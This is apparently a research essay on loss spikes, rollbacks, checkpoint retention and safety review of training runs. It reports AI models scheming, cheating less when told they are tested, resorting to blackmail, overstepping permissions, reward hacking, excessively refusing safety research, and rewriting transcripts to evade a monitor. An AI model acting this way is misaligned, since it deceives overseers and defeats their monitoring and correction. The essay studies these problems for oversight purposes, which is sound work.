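Emergent misalignment is less settled than the monitor's figures might suggest. In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) reproduced it in a 14-billion-weight Qwen model by training on risky financial advice, then safe advice, then risky advice again. The safe advice seemed to cure the model within about 40 examples, and the second round of risky advice had little effect. However, the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. When the researchers made the lengths similar, the second round made the model misaligned again.

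Rao and colleagues found that spikes in the gradient norm did not reliably mark changes in behaviour. The norm spiked near steps 700 and 1,400, when the training data changed. The model's behaviour also changed at the first switch, but before the researchers corrected the answer lengths, it stayed mostly the same at the second. Another spike near step 200 matched neither a change of data nor a change in misalignment. Earlier work had reported a sharp internal transition as misalignment set in, but Rao and colleagues could not reproduce a transition that reliably predicted misalignment.

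The effect also varies between models. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, confirmed the original result in GPT-4o, then trained 12 open models on insecure code. Only two, each with more than 200 billion weights, became misaligned in both of their runs. In the affected runs, the models had learned 93% of the coding task on average before misalignment appeared. A team watching the loss for signs of something new would probably have relaxed by then.

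This seems to conflict with the trait monitor's results, since Nghiem and colleagues found plenty of misalignment in models with 7 to 9 billion weights. The training data probably explains much of the difference. Two of their three test sets consisted of bad advice, while one of their models trained on insecure code gave misaligned answers only 4% of the time. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) changed the format of training examples but not their content, and found that format alone could largely determine how much misalignment resulted. Requests for advice look more like the misalignment test questions than code does.

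The way researchers count misaligned answers also matters. *Position* (2026), which argues that this field needs stronger evidence, describes models trained on harmless but unusual preferences in art and others trained on toilet humour. About 5.9% and 4.5% of their coherent answers, respectively, counted as misaligned, similar to the 4% that an earlier study reported for models trained on deliberately harmful code. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) adds that a single rate depends on the judge, the cut-off and the prompts, and can make a loss of ability look like a change in behaviour. This confusion would be a serious problem when evaluating a damaged model saved during a loss spike.

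Nghiem and colleagues dealt with some of this by excluding incoherent answers and having a second AI model judge the rest. The two models agreed on which of the 36 test runs ended up dangerous. That makes the labels more trustworthy, but it doesn't show that the same monitor would recognise other kinds of harmful behaviour.

Ordinary behavioural tests might give more warning than activations, if researchers can find the right early signs. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) found that a model trained on insecure code started writing vulnerable code slightly before it became broadly misaligned. *Emergent Misalignment*, a conference abstract on a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, reports a longer gap. When trained on flawed medical data, the model began making things up 18 to 22 checkpoints before it showed malicious traits. It also made more things up when trained on flawed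 mathematics data, but it never showed malicious traits.

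## Deciding what to log and keep

To reconstruct an intervention months later, someone needs to know what the run was doing, what the team changed and why. Nearly all of that fits in small log files. Checkpoints, which are saved copies of the model, take up far more space, so a team can log everything but has to choose which checkpoints to keep.

### A record of every intervention

The table lists what a full record would contain, with sizes for the pre-training of K2-Horizon's largest model.

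| Record | Question it answers | What is lost without it | Size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsmoothed loss at every step, on every branch | When did the spike start, how high did it go and how long did it last? | Short spikes, and everything on erased branches | 1.8 MB |
| Gradient norm before clipping, for each layer and type of weight | Where in the model did the trouble start? | The location, since nobody can split up a whole-model norm afterwards | 1.1 GB |
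| Identifiers of the text sequences in each batch, in order | What was the model training on? | The link between a spike and its text | 15 GB |
| Skipped updates, with the trigger and its value | Which text had no effect on the weights? | Any chance of an accurate replay | Tiny |
| Random state and position in the data | Did a replay differ because of a change or by chance? | A fair comparison between two branches | Tiny |
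| Every restart and rollback, with its reason | What did the team change, and why? | The reason | Tiny |
| Checkpoint from before the spike, with optimizer state | What caused the spike? | A replay that starts close enough to reproduce it | About 4.6 TB |
| Checkpoint from inside the spike | How did the model behave? | The model's behaviour on that branch | 0.76 TB for the weights |

The log sizes assume four bytes per number, ten types of weight in each of the model's 61 layers, and an eight-byte identifier for each of the 4,096 sequences in a batch. They include each of the 450,000 steps once, so steps on erased branches would make the logs larger. The logs total about 16 GB, or 2% of one copy of the weights, so there is no need to thin them to save space.

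Each log entry needs the data stage and the training segment as well as the step number, because step numbers can repeat within a run. In the *K2-Horizon* run, the counter went back to one at the start of the second data stage, so the run has two steps numbered 199,500. The team resumed from the first of these many times. Checkpoint names need the stage and segment too, because a replay that saves under the same name can overwrite the checkpoint from the branch it replaces.

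Anyone with the full logs can work out that a rollback happened, because the step numbers overlap, but the reason for it is harder to recover. The K2 Team distinguishes routine automatic restarts from interventions, which it defines as deliberate human changes to the configuration, data or code. But its published counts classify each resume by how far back it went, whatever triggered it, so they don't show what caused the five rollbacks that didn't follow a spike episode.

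*K2-V2* had to work out from the loss which abandoned segments were failures. A one-line reason written when each segment ended would also have made that unnecessary.

A useful log entry would record the checkpoint that training resumed from, the last step of the abandoned branch, the trigger, every setting that changed, and who made the decision. It should also include the software version and the machines in use, since both can affect rounding.

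Software makes some of these changes automatically. The system in *Every FLOP Counts* can lower the learning rate and return skipped examples to later batches, so its log needs to include the learning rate used at each step and the actual order of the data, which depends on which batches spiked.

Even without such changes, a seed (the starting number for a random generator) may not be enough to recover the data order. The K2 Team shuffled its corpus with fixed seeds, but it can reproduce that order only with the same input files and execution set-up. Storing 15 GB of identifiers is safer than hoping to recreate that set-up years later.

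### The storage bill

The weights of the largest K2-Horizon model take up 758 GB, which is 379 billion numbers at two bytes each. A checkpoint that training can resume from is much larger. The K2 Team keeps a more precise master copy of the weights during training, at four bytes each, and Adam needs its two running averages for every weight. If those averages also take four bytes each, as they do in Open-1B, the total is

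$$379 \times 10^9 \times (4 + 4 + 4)\ \text{bytes} \approx 4.55\ \text{TB},$$

or six times the size of the weights alone.

| Checkpoints kept | Number | Weights only | With optimizer state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every regular checkpoint (250 steps apart) | 1,800 | 1.4 PB | 8.2 PB |
| Milestones (5,000 steps apart) | 90 | 68 TB | 410 TB |
| Two for each of the 40 rollbacks | 80 | 61 TB | 364 TB |

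Keeping everything would be very expensive, but keeping two sets of weights for every rollback takes less space than keeping the milestones. For comparison, the team has published 68 checkpoints of this model, which total about 52 terabytes if each is as large as the final one.

The 758 GB 16-bit copy of the weights is enough to test how a model behaves, because the model does its forward calculations at that precision. Finding out why the loss spiked also requires the optimizer's state, because Adam's averages may be the cause. A sensible compromise is to keep the full state from before each spike and only the weights from during it, which would take about 212 TB for 40 rollbacks.

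The drawback is that nobody could then resume the abandoned branch exactly. Training can continue from the weights alone, as the K2 Team did at the start of its second data stage, with a fresh optimizer and a 1,000-step warm-up. But with a fresh optimizer, the model might develop differently than it would have on the original branch.

The software has already saved the checkpoint from before a spike, so the team only has to exempt it from deletion.

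Saving a checkpoint from inside a spike takes more planning. A four-step spike has a 1.6% chance of including a regular save, and even a spike bad enough to stop the run can fall between saves. One of the failed attempts from step 199,500 stopped at step 199,543. The next regular save was due at step 199,750, so the schedule alone would have kept no checkpoint from that spike.

One remedy is to save the model just before stopping a run. The K2 Team's job manager already has a command that ends a run cleanly, and that command could also save the model. The number of saves would need a limit, because the team's run resumed from step 200,500 more than forty times, and 40 sets of weights would take up 30 TB. Keeping the saves from the first and last attempts would probably be enough.

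A team should also keep some pairs of checkpoints from uneventful stretches, to compare with the pairs saved around spikes. Twenty such pairs would add 30 TB of weights.

### What the K2 Team keeps

The K2 Team keeps K2-Horizon's milestone checkpoints for evaluation and deletes most others as they age. A scheduled job also copies completed checkpoints to Amazon's cloud storage in case the cluster's storage fails, but *K2-Horizon* does not give a retention period for those copies.

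On average, a spike at a random point in the run comes 2,500 steps after the last milestone. To get back to it from there, the team would have to repeat about 84 billion tokens of training, or 0.6% of pre-training, and the spike might not happen again.

The monitor for the older K2-V2 model comes closer to what an investigator would want, because it also "backs up relevant checkpoints" when it rolls a run back. *K2-V2* does not define "relevant", but having the rollback trigger the backup is the right idea because nobody has to remember to do it. *K2-Horizon* says its monitor follows the same design but doesn't mention the backup.

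### Replaying a step exactly

A team that could repeat any step exactly would need fewer checkpoints, because it could regenerate the weights from inside a spike. Ordinary training software doesn't guarantee exact repetition, because it may add numbers in a different order each time, which can change the rounding. In 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, for example, adding 1 to 100,000,000 and then subtracting 100,000,000 gives 0, because the format can't represent 100,000,001, but subtracting first and then adding 1 gives 1.

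Donaghy and colleagues built Open-1B so that every step gives bit-for-bit the same result on Nvidia and Apple graphics processors and ordinary CPUs. The "deterministic mode" in common training software is weaker, because it repeats a result only on the same machine with the same setup.

Their software adds the numbers in every sum in a fixed order. Where machines differ in capability, it matches the least capable one. For example, Apple's graphics processors treat extremely small numbers as zero, so the software makes every other machine do the same. It computes each random number from the seed and the number's position in the sequence, so the random numbers are the same however many processors share the work.

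The order of the text is fixed too. The software uses the seed and the list of data files to define one long sequence of text windows, then divides the windows among the processors. Window 50 goes to processor 2 if there are 48 processors and to processor 18 if there are 32, but the model trains on it at the same step in both cases.

To resume, the software needs a short record of its position in the data:

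- how many documents it has taken from each source
- how many times it has been through each source
- the state of the random generator that picks the next source
- the text left over from the last window

At every step, the software also computes a hash, a short digital fingerprint, of the text, weights, gradients and optimizer state. An auditor can load one of the published checkpoints, which are 100 steps apart, repeat the cluster's work on one machine and compare hashes. For most of the run, repeating a step means processing 288 small batches one after another and adding their gradients in the order the cluster used.

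This would let an auditor find out what a skipped update would have done, which ordinary logs don't record. Open-1B, for example, skipped an update at step 43,737 because the gradient was too large. An auditor could start from step 43,700, replay fewer than 40 steps to reach the exact weights that produced that gradient, and then apply the update.

Exact repeatability would also change how restarts work. The K2 Team's runs varied, so it could restart from step 199,500 and hope for a different outcome. In an exactly repeatable run, restarting from the same checkpoint with the same batches would reproduce the spike, unless a faulty chip had caused it. The team would have to change something to get past the spike, and recording that change would be enough to reproduce both the original branch and the new one.

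### The price of exact replay

On six servers with 48 processors, Open-1B's software handled about 217,000 tokens a second. PyTorch, the standard training software, handled 1.14 million with the same model design, 5.2 times as many. The released run hashed at every step, which added about six seconds a step and reduced Open-1B's speed to 169,000 tokens a second. Training on 400 billion tokens took nearly 28 days, but would have taken about four at the PyTorch speed.

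Donaghy and colleagues computed the hashes on the servers' main processors and expect to remove nearly all of the hashing delay by moving the work to the graphics processors. However, the figure of 5.2 may be too optimistic for a cluster with a faster network. The gap was 6.8 times on a single server, and it narrowed on six servers partly because a slow network held PyTorch back.

The team had also traded precision for speed. Much of Open-1B runs in 8-bit arithmetic, and by the end of training its loss differed from the 16-bit PyTorch version's by about 0.2. With 16-bit arithmetic, the exact software was 12 times slower than PyTorch on one server.

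Scaling this up to a model like K2-Horizon's largest would be difficult. Each of its steps has seven times as many tokens as most of Open-1B's, and each token uses about 15 times as many weights, so a step needs roughly 100 times as much arithmetic. Not counting hashing and communication, a single processor of the same type would take about 15 minutes to run one Open-1B step and more than a day to run one K2-Horizon step. The 40 or so K2-Horizon steps from the checkpoint at step 199,500 to the spike would take it well over a month. The model's full training state would also be about 30 times the memory of one of the K2 Team's processors.

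Large clusters also have more sums whose order must be fixed. Open-1B's method for combining gradients between servers sends the whole gradient at every stage, and the number of stages grows with the logarithm of the number of servers. In a test on six servers, it took 2.8 seconds, compared with 0.8 seconds for the usual method. With 512 servers, there would be nine stages. K2-Horizon also splits layers across processors, which Open-1B doesn't do, so the software would have to fix the order of the sums within those layers as well.

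Donaghy and colleagues accept that nobody can replay even their own run on one machine. They propose that many volunteers each check a few steps. That could work for a small public model, but a company that keeps its weights secret could not use it.

A company investigating its own spikes only has to get the same result twice on its own cluster, for the few hundred steps between a saved checkpoint and a spike. That should add less overhead than matching results across different kinds of hardware, though the Open-1B measurements don't cover this case.

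Exact replay also can't detect erased branches, because matching hashes prove only that the published steps produced the published weights. A developer could train three branches, abandon two and release an accurate record of the third. The log of restarts and rollbacks is therefore still necessary, and an outsider has to trust that it is complete.

### What the EU's Code of Practice requires

The European Union's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to document them, and a voluntary Code of Practice sets out one way to comply. According to the European Commission, the Code's transparency and copyright chapters are for all such developers, while its safety and security chapter is only for the few with the most advanced models. The Commission's *General Purpose AI Code of Practice, Transparency Chapter* leaves the extra documentation for those models to the safety chapter,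 which is the place to look for rules on training records.

The Act presumes that a model belongs to the advanced group if its training took more than $10^{25}$ arithmetic operations. Pre-training the largest K2-Horizon model took about $2 \times 10^{24}$, a fifth of that threshold, by the usual rough rule of six operations per active weight per token. That run, which has some of the best public records of loss spikes, would therefore probably fall outside the chapter.

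The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* covers training. Developers who sign it agree to run lighter tests at "trigger points" throughout a model's life, including before release, and to explain how they chose those points. Its examples of trigger points include elapsed time, training compute and stages of development, but not loss spikes or rollbacks.

Tests at regular intervals would mostly miss the branches of training that rollbacks erase. If the K2 Team had tested its largest model ten times at equal intervals in pre-training, there would have been only about a 9% chance that any test fell within the 4,217 steps discarded by even the deepest rollback. But the Code's list of trigger points is open-ended, so a developer could add "any rollback that follows a spike" to its own framework without waiting for the Code to change.

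The relevant chapter of the Code of Practice lists four things that developers must keep for ten years: descriptions of the model's architecture, how it fits into larger systems, the safety tests and their results, and the safety measures. This is narrower than the duty to retain "detailed records of safety and risk management activities" described in the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice*. Developers must also keep track of key decisions that form part of their risk assessment. An engineer's decision to roll back a run would be covered only if the company treated it as a safety matter.

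None of the chapter's ten commitments mentions training instability, checkpoints or abandoned branches. A developer must report all test results relevant to the serious risks "stemming from the model", and the chapter defines a model broadly enough to include several versions. The examples it gives are the most advanced versions, those with few safeguards and those in wide use. People could disagree about whether a branch that the developer abandoned halfway through training counts as a version.

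The chapter's introduction gives a good argument for keeping more. It says developers should document relevant information in advance, because information about the events leading up to a serious incident may be "lost, overwritten, or fragmented" by the time they learn of the incident. After an incident, they must analyse its root cause and keep the documentation for at least five years. A developer that had deleted the relevant checkpoints would have little left to analyse if the cause lay in training.

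The same chapter also gives a reason to delete checkpoints eventually. Developers must protect a model's weights from theft until they publish or securely delete them. Each extra checkpoint of an unreleased model is another copy someone could steal, so a team that exempts checkpoints from deletion should also decide who may use them and when the exemption ends.

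## Reviewing a spike for safety

A team that has kept its logs and checkpoints still has to decide which spikes to examine closely. Most are brief, and testing the model's behaviour around every one would take a lot of staff time. It makes more sense to sort the spikes first and run behavioural tests on the few that could have changed the model.

### Sorting the episodes

Spikes are easiest to sort by width, because the loss log already contains it. A cut-off of ten steps would match the window that the K2 Team's monitor uses before it relaunches a run. At least half of the first-stage episodes on K2-Horizon's accepted trajectory would fall below that cut-off. A narrow spike still needs review if the loss settles at a higher level afterwards.

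If a run keeps spiking when replayed from the same checkpoint, as K2-Horizon's did near step 199,500, the repeated spikes need only one review, which can start from that checkpoint.

A spike is a lower priority for review if its cause is known and a replay or recomputation has confirmed it. For a long episode, though, knowing the cause isn't enough to rule out a safety-relevant change. In the grokking experiments, rounding errors caused the slingshot spikes, but the small models often improved at the same moment.

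| Episode | Action |
|---|---|
| Under ten steps, loss back to its old level | Log it, and test a random sample |
| Under ten steps, but recurs on replay | Treat the repeats as one case and test the checkpoint they start from |
| Ten steps or more, cause confirmed | Run a short set of tests on checkpoints from before and after |
| Ten steps or more, cause unknown | Compare all the checkpoints described below |
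| Any rollback, whatever set it off | Compare all the checkpoints and record the decision |

Without the random sample, nobody would find out if the sorting rule was wrong, but the sample can't prove much. If a team tested 30 narrow spikes and found no real changes, up to about 10% of narrow spikes could still involve one (at 95% confidence).

### Comparing the checkpoints

The full comparison uses four checkpoints: one from before the spike, one from during it, one from after the loss has recovered, and one from the replay at the same step as the recovered model. The replay checkpoint shows how much the model would have changed without the spike.

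Suppose a model complies with 10% of harmful requests before a spike and 16% after recovery, while the replay complies with 15%. Ordinary training then explains nearly all of the rise, and the remaining one-point gap is probably noise. Without the replay, the team could mistake the whole rise for an effect of the spike. To have an 80% chance of detecting a real difference between 15% and 20%, the team would need about 900 prompts for each checkpoint.

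The comparison is harder to interpret if the replay also used different data or a lower learning rate. If the team trained through the spike, there is no replay, so reviewers have to use the saved pairs of checkpoints from uneventful stretches for comparison instead.

Tests designed for finished chatbots may not work on a model in the middle of pre-training, which has had little practice in following instructions. One alternative is to give the model the start of a text and compare the probabilities of two ways to continue it:

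$$\ln p(\text{harmful}) - \ln p(\text{harmless}).$$

Li and Sreedhar used the same kind of margin to track the choice between "she" and "he". During a severe spike, the team would also need pairs unrelated to safety, to distinguish a shift towards harmful text from a general loss of ability.

Teams often stop a bad branch early, which leaves no recovered model to test. They could let one branch in every few run until its loss comes down, as LLM360 did with K2-65B. For K2-Horizon's largest model, another 1,000 steps would add about 0.2% to the cost of pre-training.

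Engineers can resume training at once and test the saved checkpoints later. If they find a worrying tendency, they can check whether the current model has it too.

### Writing down the decision

The run's log already lists the engineers' changes. The reviewers add a record of what they tested, what difference they had agreed in advance to treat as real, and what they found. They then decide whether to close the case, repeat the tests at later checkpoints, or refer the case to someone with the authority to stop the run.

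The record also needs to show whether the person who chose which branch to continue had seen any behavioural results, because this affects how much anyone can later conclude from the same tests.

### The workload for one large run

K2-Horizon's largest model had 376 spike episodes in pre-training, counting both data stages and the erased branches, but only 40 rollbacks. Testing four checkpoints per episode would require 1,504 sets of tests, compared with 160 for testing four per rollback.

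Testing would take little computing power compared with training. Generating a token takes roughly a third as much arithmetic as training on one, so a test with a million tokens of answers would need about 1% of the arithmetic in one of this model's training steps. Generating text uses processors less efficiently than training does, but even at a tenth of the efficiency, 1,504 such tests would take about as much computing time as 150 training steps.

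Staff time is harder to find. If each case took half a working day, 376 cases would take 188 working days and 40 would take 20.

False alarms add to that. Nobody has validated a behaviour monitor for pre-training, so the table is only an illustration. It uses the error rates of about 2% that Nghiem and colleagues measured for their trait monitor during fine-tuning, and assumes one reading per case.

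| Cases checked | Number | False alarms if every case is harmless | Share of alarms that are real if one case is harmful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every spike episode | 376 | 7.5 | About 12% |
| Every rollback | 40 | 0.8 | About 56% |

With four readings per case, the expected number of false alarms rises to about 30 and 3. They would probably come in clusters, because dozens of episodes started from nearly identical weights. A different kind of test would be a better second check than rerunning the same monitor, which would probably repeat its mistake.

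A real monitor for pre-training could raise far more false alarms. At the 25.5% false-alarm rate of the "evil" persona monitor in the same experiments, 376 harmless episodes would produce about 96 false alarms, and reviewers would soon stop taking alarms seriously.

So rollbacks are the better place to start. The plan should also include a sample of the 154 episodes that the K2 Team trained through, which a review of rollbacks alone would miss. The five rollbacks that did not follow a spike deserve attention too, since something else must have prompted them.

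Reviewing mid-training as well would add little work. For that stage, *K2-Horizon* reports three rollbacks and 12 spike episodes on the accepted trajectory, ten of which barely crossed the threshold. By then the model was more capable and was learning from examples of AI agents carrying out tasks, so an odd tendency would be easier to test for and probably more relevant to the finished model. It would therefore make sense to review all three rollbacks.

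### Training-run assessments

A team reviewing its own run has a conflict of interest, because the people judging whether the run should continue want it to. Apollo Research, which tests AI models for scheming, proposed in 2026 that outsiders should assess training runs as well as finished models. A scheming model covertly pursues goals its developers would not want while hiding its intentions or abilities from them. Apollo plans to carry out such assessments itself, so it has an interest in the proposal being adopted.

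One objection to reviewing a spike for safety is that, in principle, only the released model matters. If an intermediate checkpoint used slurs and the final one doesn't, testing the final model is enough. Looking back at training is therefore worthwhile only for properties that are hard to check at the end and easier to check earlier.

Apollo thinks there is roughly a 50% or greater chance that scheming is detectable during training but much harder to detect afterwards. During reinforcement learning on long tasks, a model might discover that it can protect its own goals by pretending to go along with training. At first it would have to work this out in readable written reasoning. With practice it would need fewer words, and rewards for brevity would push it to stop writing the reasoning down. A model that sometimes misbehaved too early would also learn, from being penalized, to tell when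 it was being watched.

Results from recent models give some support to the worry about final tests. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) discusses results for Claude Mythos 5.2, a model from the AI company Anthropic. In 43% of Anthropic's audit transcripts, the model's internal state linked an awareness of being tested to a choice it made, up from 36% for the earlier Claude Opus 5.5. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports a small experiment on Fable 5.2, which is the same underlying model as Mythos 5.2 with stricter safeguards. Fable 5.2 cheated in 34% of attempts at one task, but in only 7% after a line was added saying that the task was part of a benchmark. The previous version's rate barely changed, from 57% to 53%. The experiment was a couple of days' work on a single task, but the drop for Fable 5.2 is large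 enough to take seriously.

Apollo proposes three kinds of assessment.

**Checkpoint evaluations** test intermediate versions of the model. The developer can run a fixed set of tests and send the assessors the results, or give them access to the checkpoints so they can follow up on anything odd. Apollo prefers giving access but thinks developers could start running fixed tests right away.

In **data inspections**, reviewers look at what the model trained on: example answers, reinforcement-learning tasks, the programs that grade them, and the model's own attempts. This can show whether training rewarded the bad behaviour, which a checkpoint test can't. For a first trial, Apollo suggests finding two neighbouring checkpoints that behave very differently and sharing only the data used between them. Checkpoints from either side of a spike would fit if their behaviour differed. In the K2-Horizon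 run, the data between two regular checkpoints would be about 8 billion tokens.

**Process reviews** examine the developer's decisions. At each branch point or change of data, the developer would record what it saw and how it responded. Apollo's examples include an instability, a failed safety test and something alarming in the model's reasoning. A log of spikes and rollbacks is therefore already part of a process review.

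The proposal covers the later stages of training, and Apollo doubts that scheming would arise in pre-training. Predicting the next token puts little pressure on a model to pursue goals, and the model would have to scheme without written reasoning. If scheming did arise then, Apollo expects that nobody could detect it without much better interpretability tools. On that view, a pre-training loss spike is a poor place to look for scheming.

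Other problems may still begin in pre-training. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), a risk assessment of its model Claude Mythos Preview, attributes to pre-training the tendency of some Claude models to resort to blackmail in tests, and says that later training had not suppressed this tendency enough. Anthropic considers this kind of misalignment harder to detect during training but less severe, because it sees no reason to expect the misalignment to be strategic or consistent.

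### When rolling back becomes selection

A developer that sees bad behaviour can go back to an earlier checkpoint and try again. Each decision to do so may be sensible, but Apollo argues that a long series of them is itself a form of optimisation. The process keeps whatever passes the developer's checks, including models that only appear to behave well.

A simple model shows when this matters. Suppose a share $g$ of branches are good and a share $h$ are bad in a way that the test can't see. The rest fail the test. If the team rolls back until a branch passes, the chance that the final model is bad is

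$$\frac{h}{g+h}.$$

The table uses invented figures and treats the branches as independent, which real branches of one run are not.

| Good | Fail the test | Bad but pass | Chance that the final model is bad | Branches discarded for each one kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 8% | 2% | 2.2% | 0.09 |
| 45% | 50% | 5% | 10% | 1 |
| 4% | 95% | 1% | 20% | 19 |

In every row, the rollbacks make a bad outcome less likely than taking the first branch would. But the final model always passes the test, so an outsider who sees only that result can't tell the first row from the last. Knowing the number of discarded branches would let them tell the two apart, which is a good reason to require developers to record it.

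Choosing among branches still has only a weak effect. Picking one of 20 conveys at most about 4.3 bits of information, far too little to create sophisticated concealment that wasn't already there. Adding training data after each failure has a much stronger effect because it changes the weights directly. Apollo worries most about a developer that notices alarming reasoning and trains the model on examples of nicer reasoning. If the developer does this often enough, it becomes hard to distinguish from training the model to hide its reasoning.

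An experiment at Anthropic shows how much repetition matters. Staff asked Mythos Preview to rewrite transcripts of reward hacking, in which a model gets a high score without properly doing the task, so that a monitor would miss the cheating. After one rewrite, the monitor still caught every kind of hack often enough to raise a serious alarm. With up to 50 rewrites and access to the monitor's reasoning, about 40% of the hacks were no longer caught that often. Anthropic calls this test unrealistically harsh because it doesn't train models against the monitor. A team that rolls back a few times gives the model far less opportunity to evade a monitor.

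A rollback for a numerical fault is different because the team selects on the loss. In the K2-Horizon run, 29 of the 40 rollbacks came in the first data stage, when the team was not measuring its tracked benchmarks on the largest model, so those scores can't have influenced which branches it kept at that stage. The rollbacks did favour weights that train smoothly, but there is no known reason such weights would be better at hiding bad behaviour.

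The distinction can be unclear in reinforcement learning, where bad behaviour may disrupt training. In one of Apollo's examples, reward hacking becomes so intense that the model stops improving. The developer can repair the faulty grader and roll training back to before the problem began, or continue training and add data meant to overwrite the habit. Repairing the grader removes the reward for cheating, so the model has less incentive to cheat in a subtler way.

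A rollback meant to fix a numerical problem can also select for behaviour. If, after a spike, an engineer tries three checkpoints and keeps the branch that scores best on a safety test, a good score on that test is weaker evidence of the final model's safety.

Anthropic says it addresses this problem by holding some checks back, much as researchers hold back test data to avoid overfitting. When a monitor or audit finds a problem, staff build a separate, simple test that reproduces it. They develop the fix against that test, using training data that resembles neither the test nor the original monitor or audit. They don't train on the original monitor or repeatedly adjust the fix to satisfy it, so it remains a fairer check. A team reviewing spikes could similarly keep one set of behavioural tests that never influences which branch continues.

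### Objections to outside assessments

Secrecy is the most serious practical obstacle. Apollo divides the secrets into those that are valuable only in bulk, such as training data, and those that fit in a sentence, such as a new training method. Assessors can examine bulk data on the developer's own machines, with limits on how much they can take away. For a secret that someone can remember, the usual protection is a confidentiality agreement, which is much weaker. Process reviews should be easier because the developer can redact the log. For a spike, the developer could disclose that it lowered the learning rate without giving the value.

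Apollo points out that testing the final model delays its release, whereas assessors can work on checkpoints while training continues. This avoids the delay, but staff would still need time to prepare data and answer questions. Apollo also doubts that developers would get much useful debugging help in return, since they know their own systems better than any outsider.

A harder problem is the lack of an agreed test for scheming. Developers have little reason to give assessors deep access without a proven method, and assessors can't develop one without access. Apollo's approach is to begin with old training runs and small slices of data, where a leak would do less damage. There is also no agreed limit on how much selection is acceptable. These are good reasons to treat early assessments as research and not to take a clean result as proof that a model is safe.

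Some developers may think a process review is unnecessary. Apollo has the impression, from talking with their employees, that developers trace nearly all current failures to local faults, such as bad example answers or a broken grader. It worries that staff under time pressure have an incentive to reach that conclusion. Anthropic's experience only partly fits the developers' view. It traced one problem, excessive refusals of AI safety research requests, to an imbalance between existing datasets. The blackmail problem took several months to fix and, by Anthropic's account, came from pre-training. A process review could help settle the disagreement, because if most failures have local causes, the log should show specific repairs that worked.

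### What developers disclose

The Alignment Risk Update, published in April 2026, includes some of the information that a process review would cover. Anthropic checked its reinforcement-learning tasks for flaws before training, then monitored the model's attempts during training. The update reports that a technical error gave the grading code access to the model's written reasoning in about 8% of reinforcement-learning episodes, and that the same error had affected two earlier models. It also says that Anthropic added new training tasks after staff saw the model overstep its permissions in early internal use.

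These are useful disclosures about behaviour. The section on training monitoring doesn't mention loss spikes or rollbacks, though Anthropic redacted some passages to protect its intellectual property.

According to Anthropic's system card for the same model, the longer document that reports its test results, monitoring during training had picked up reward hacking that loosely resembled the later problems. Anthropic could not tell how this behaviour would carry over to real use, and it put the model into internal use without realising how much risk the model posed. A developer that monitors behaviour during training can therefore still misjudge what it finds.

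Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) judges it "somewhat unlikely" that the training of its recent models produced pervasive misalignment that the company doesn't know about. One limitation it lists is that abilities and tendencies may change suddenly with scale. Mowshowitz's *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026) says that the November system card has a section on reward hacking during training, but that its general summary of training is essentially the same as in earlier cards.

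OpenAI's system card for GPT-6 Astra explains how its alignment tests relate to training and how the model's awareness of being tested limits them. OpenAI also reports that Astra is harder to monitor than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and that it drew about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol in a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks. Both comparisons are between finished models, so they can't show whether a tendency rose and fell during training.

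Developers could add a short account of instability. For K2-Horizon's largest model, it might read: "Pre-training ran for 450,000 steps and was rolled back 40 times, 35 of them after a loss spike. The deepest rollback was 4,217 steps. No behavioural tests of the erased branches have been published." A competitor would learn little from this, but a safety reviewer would know to ask about the five rollbacks that did not follow a loss spike.
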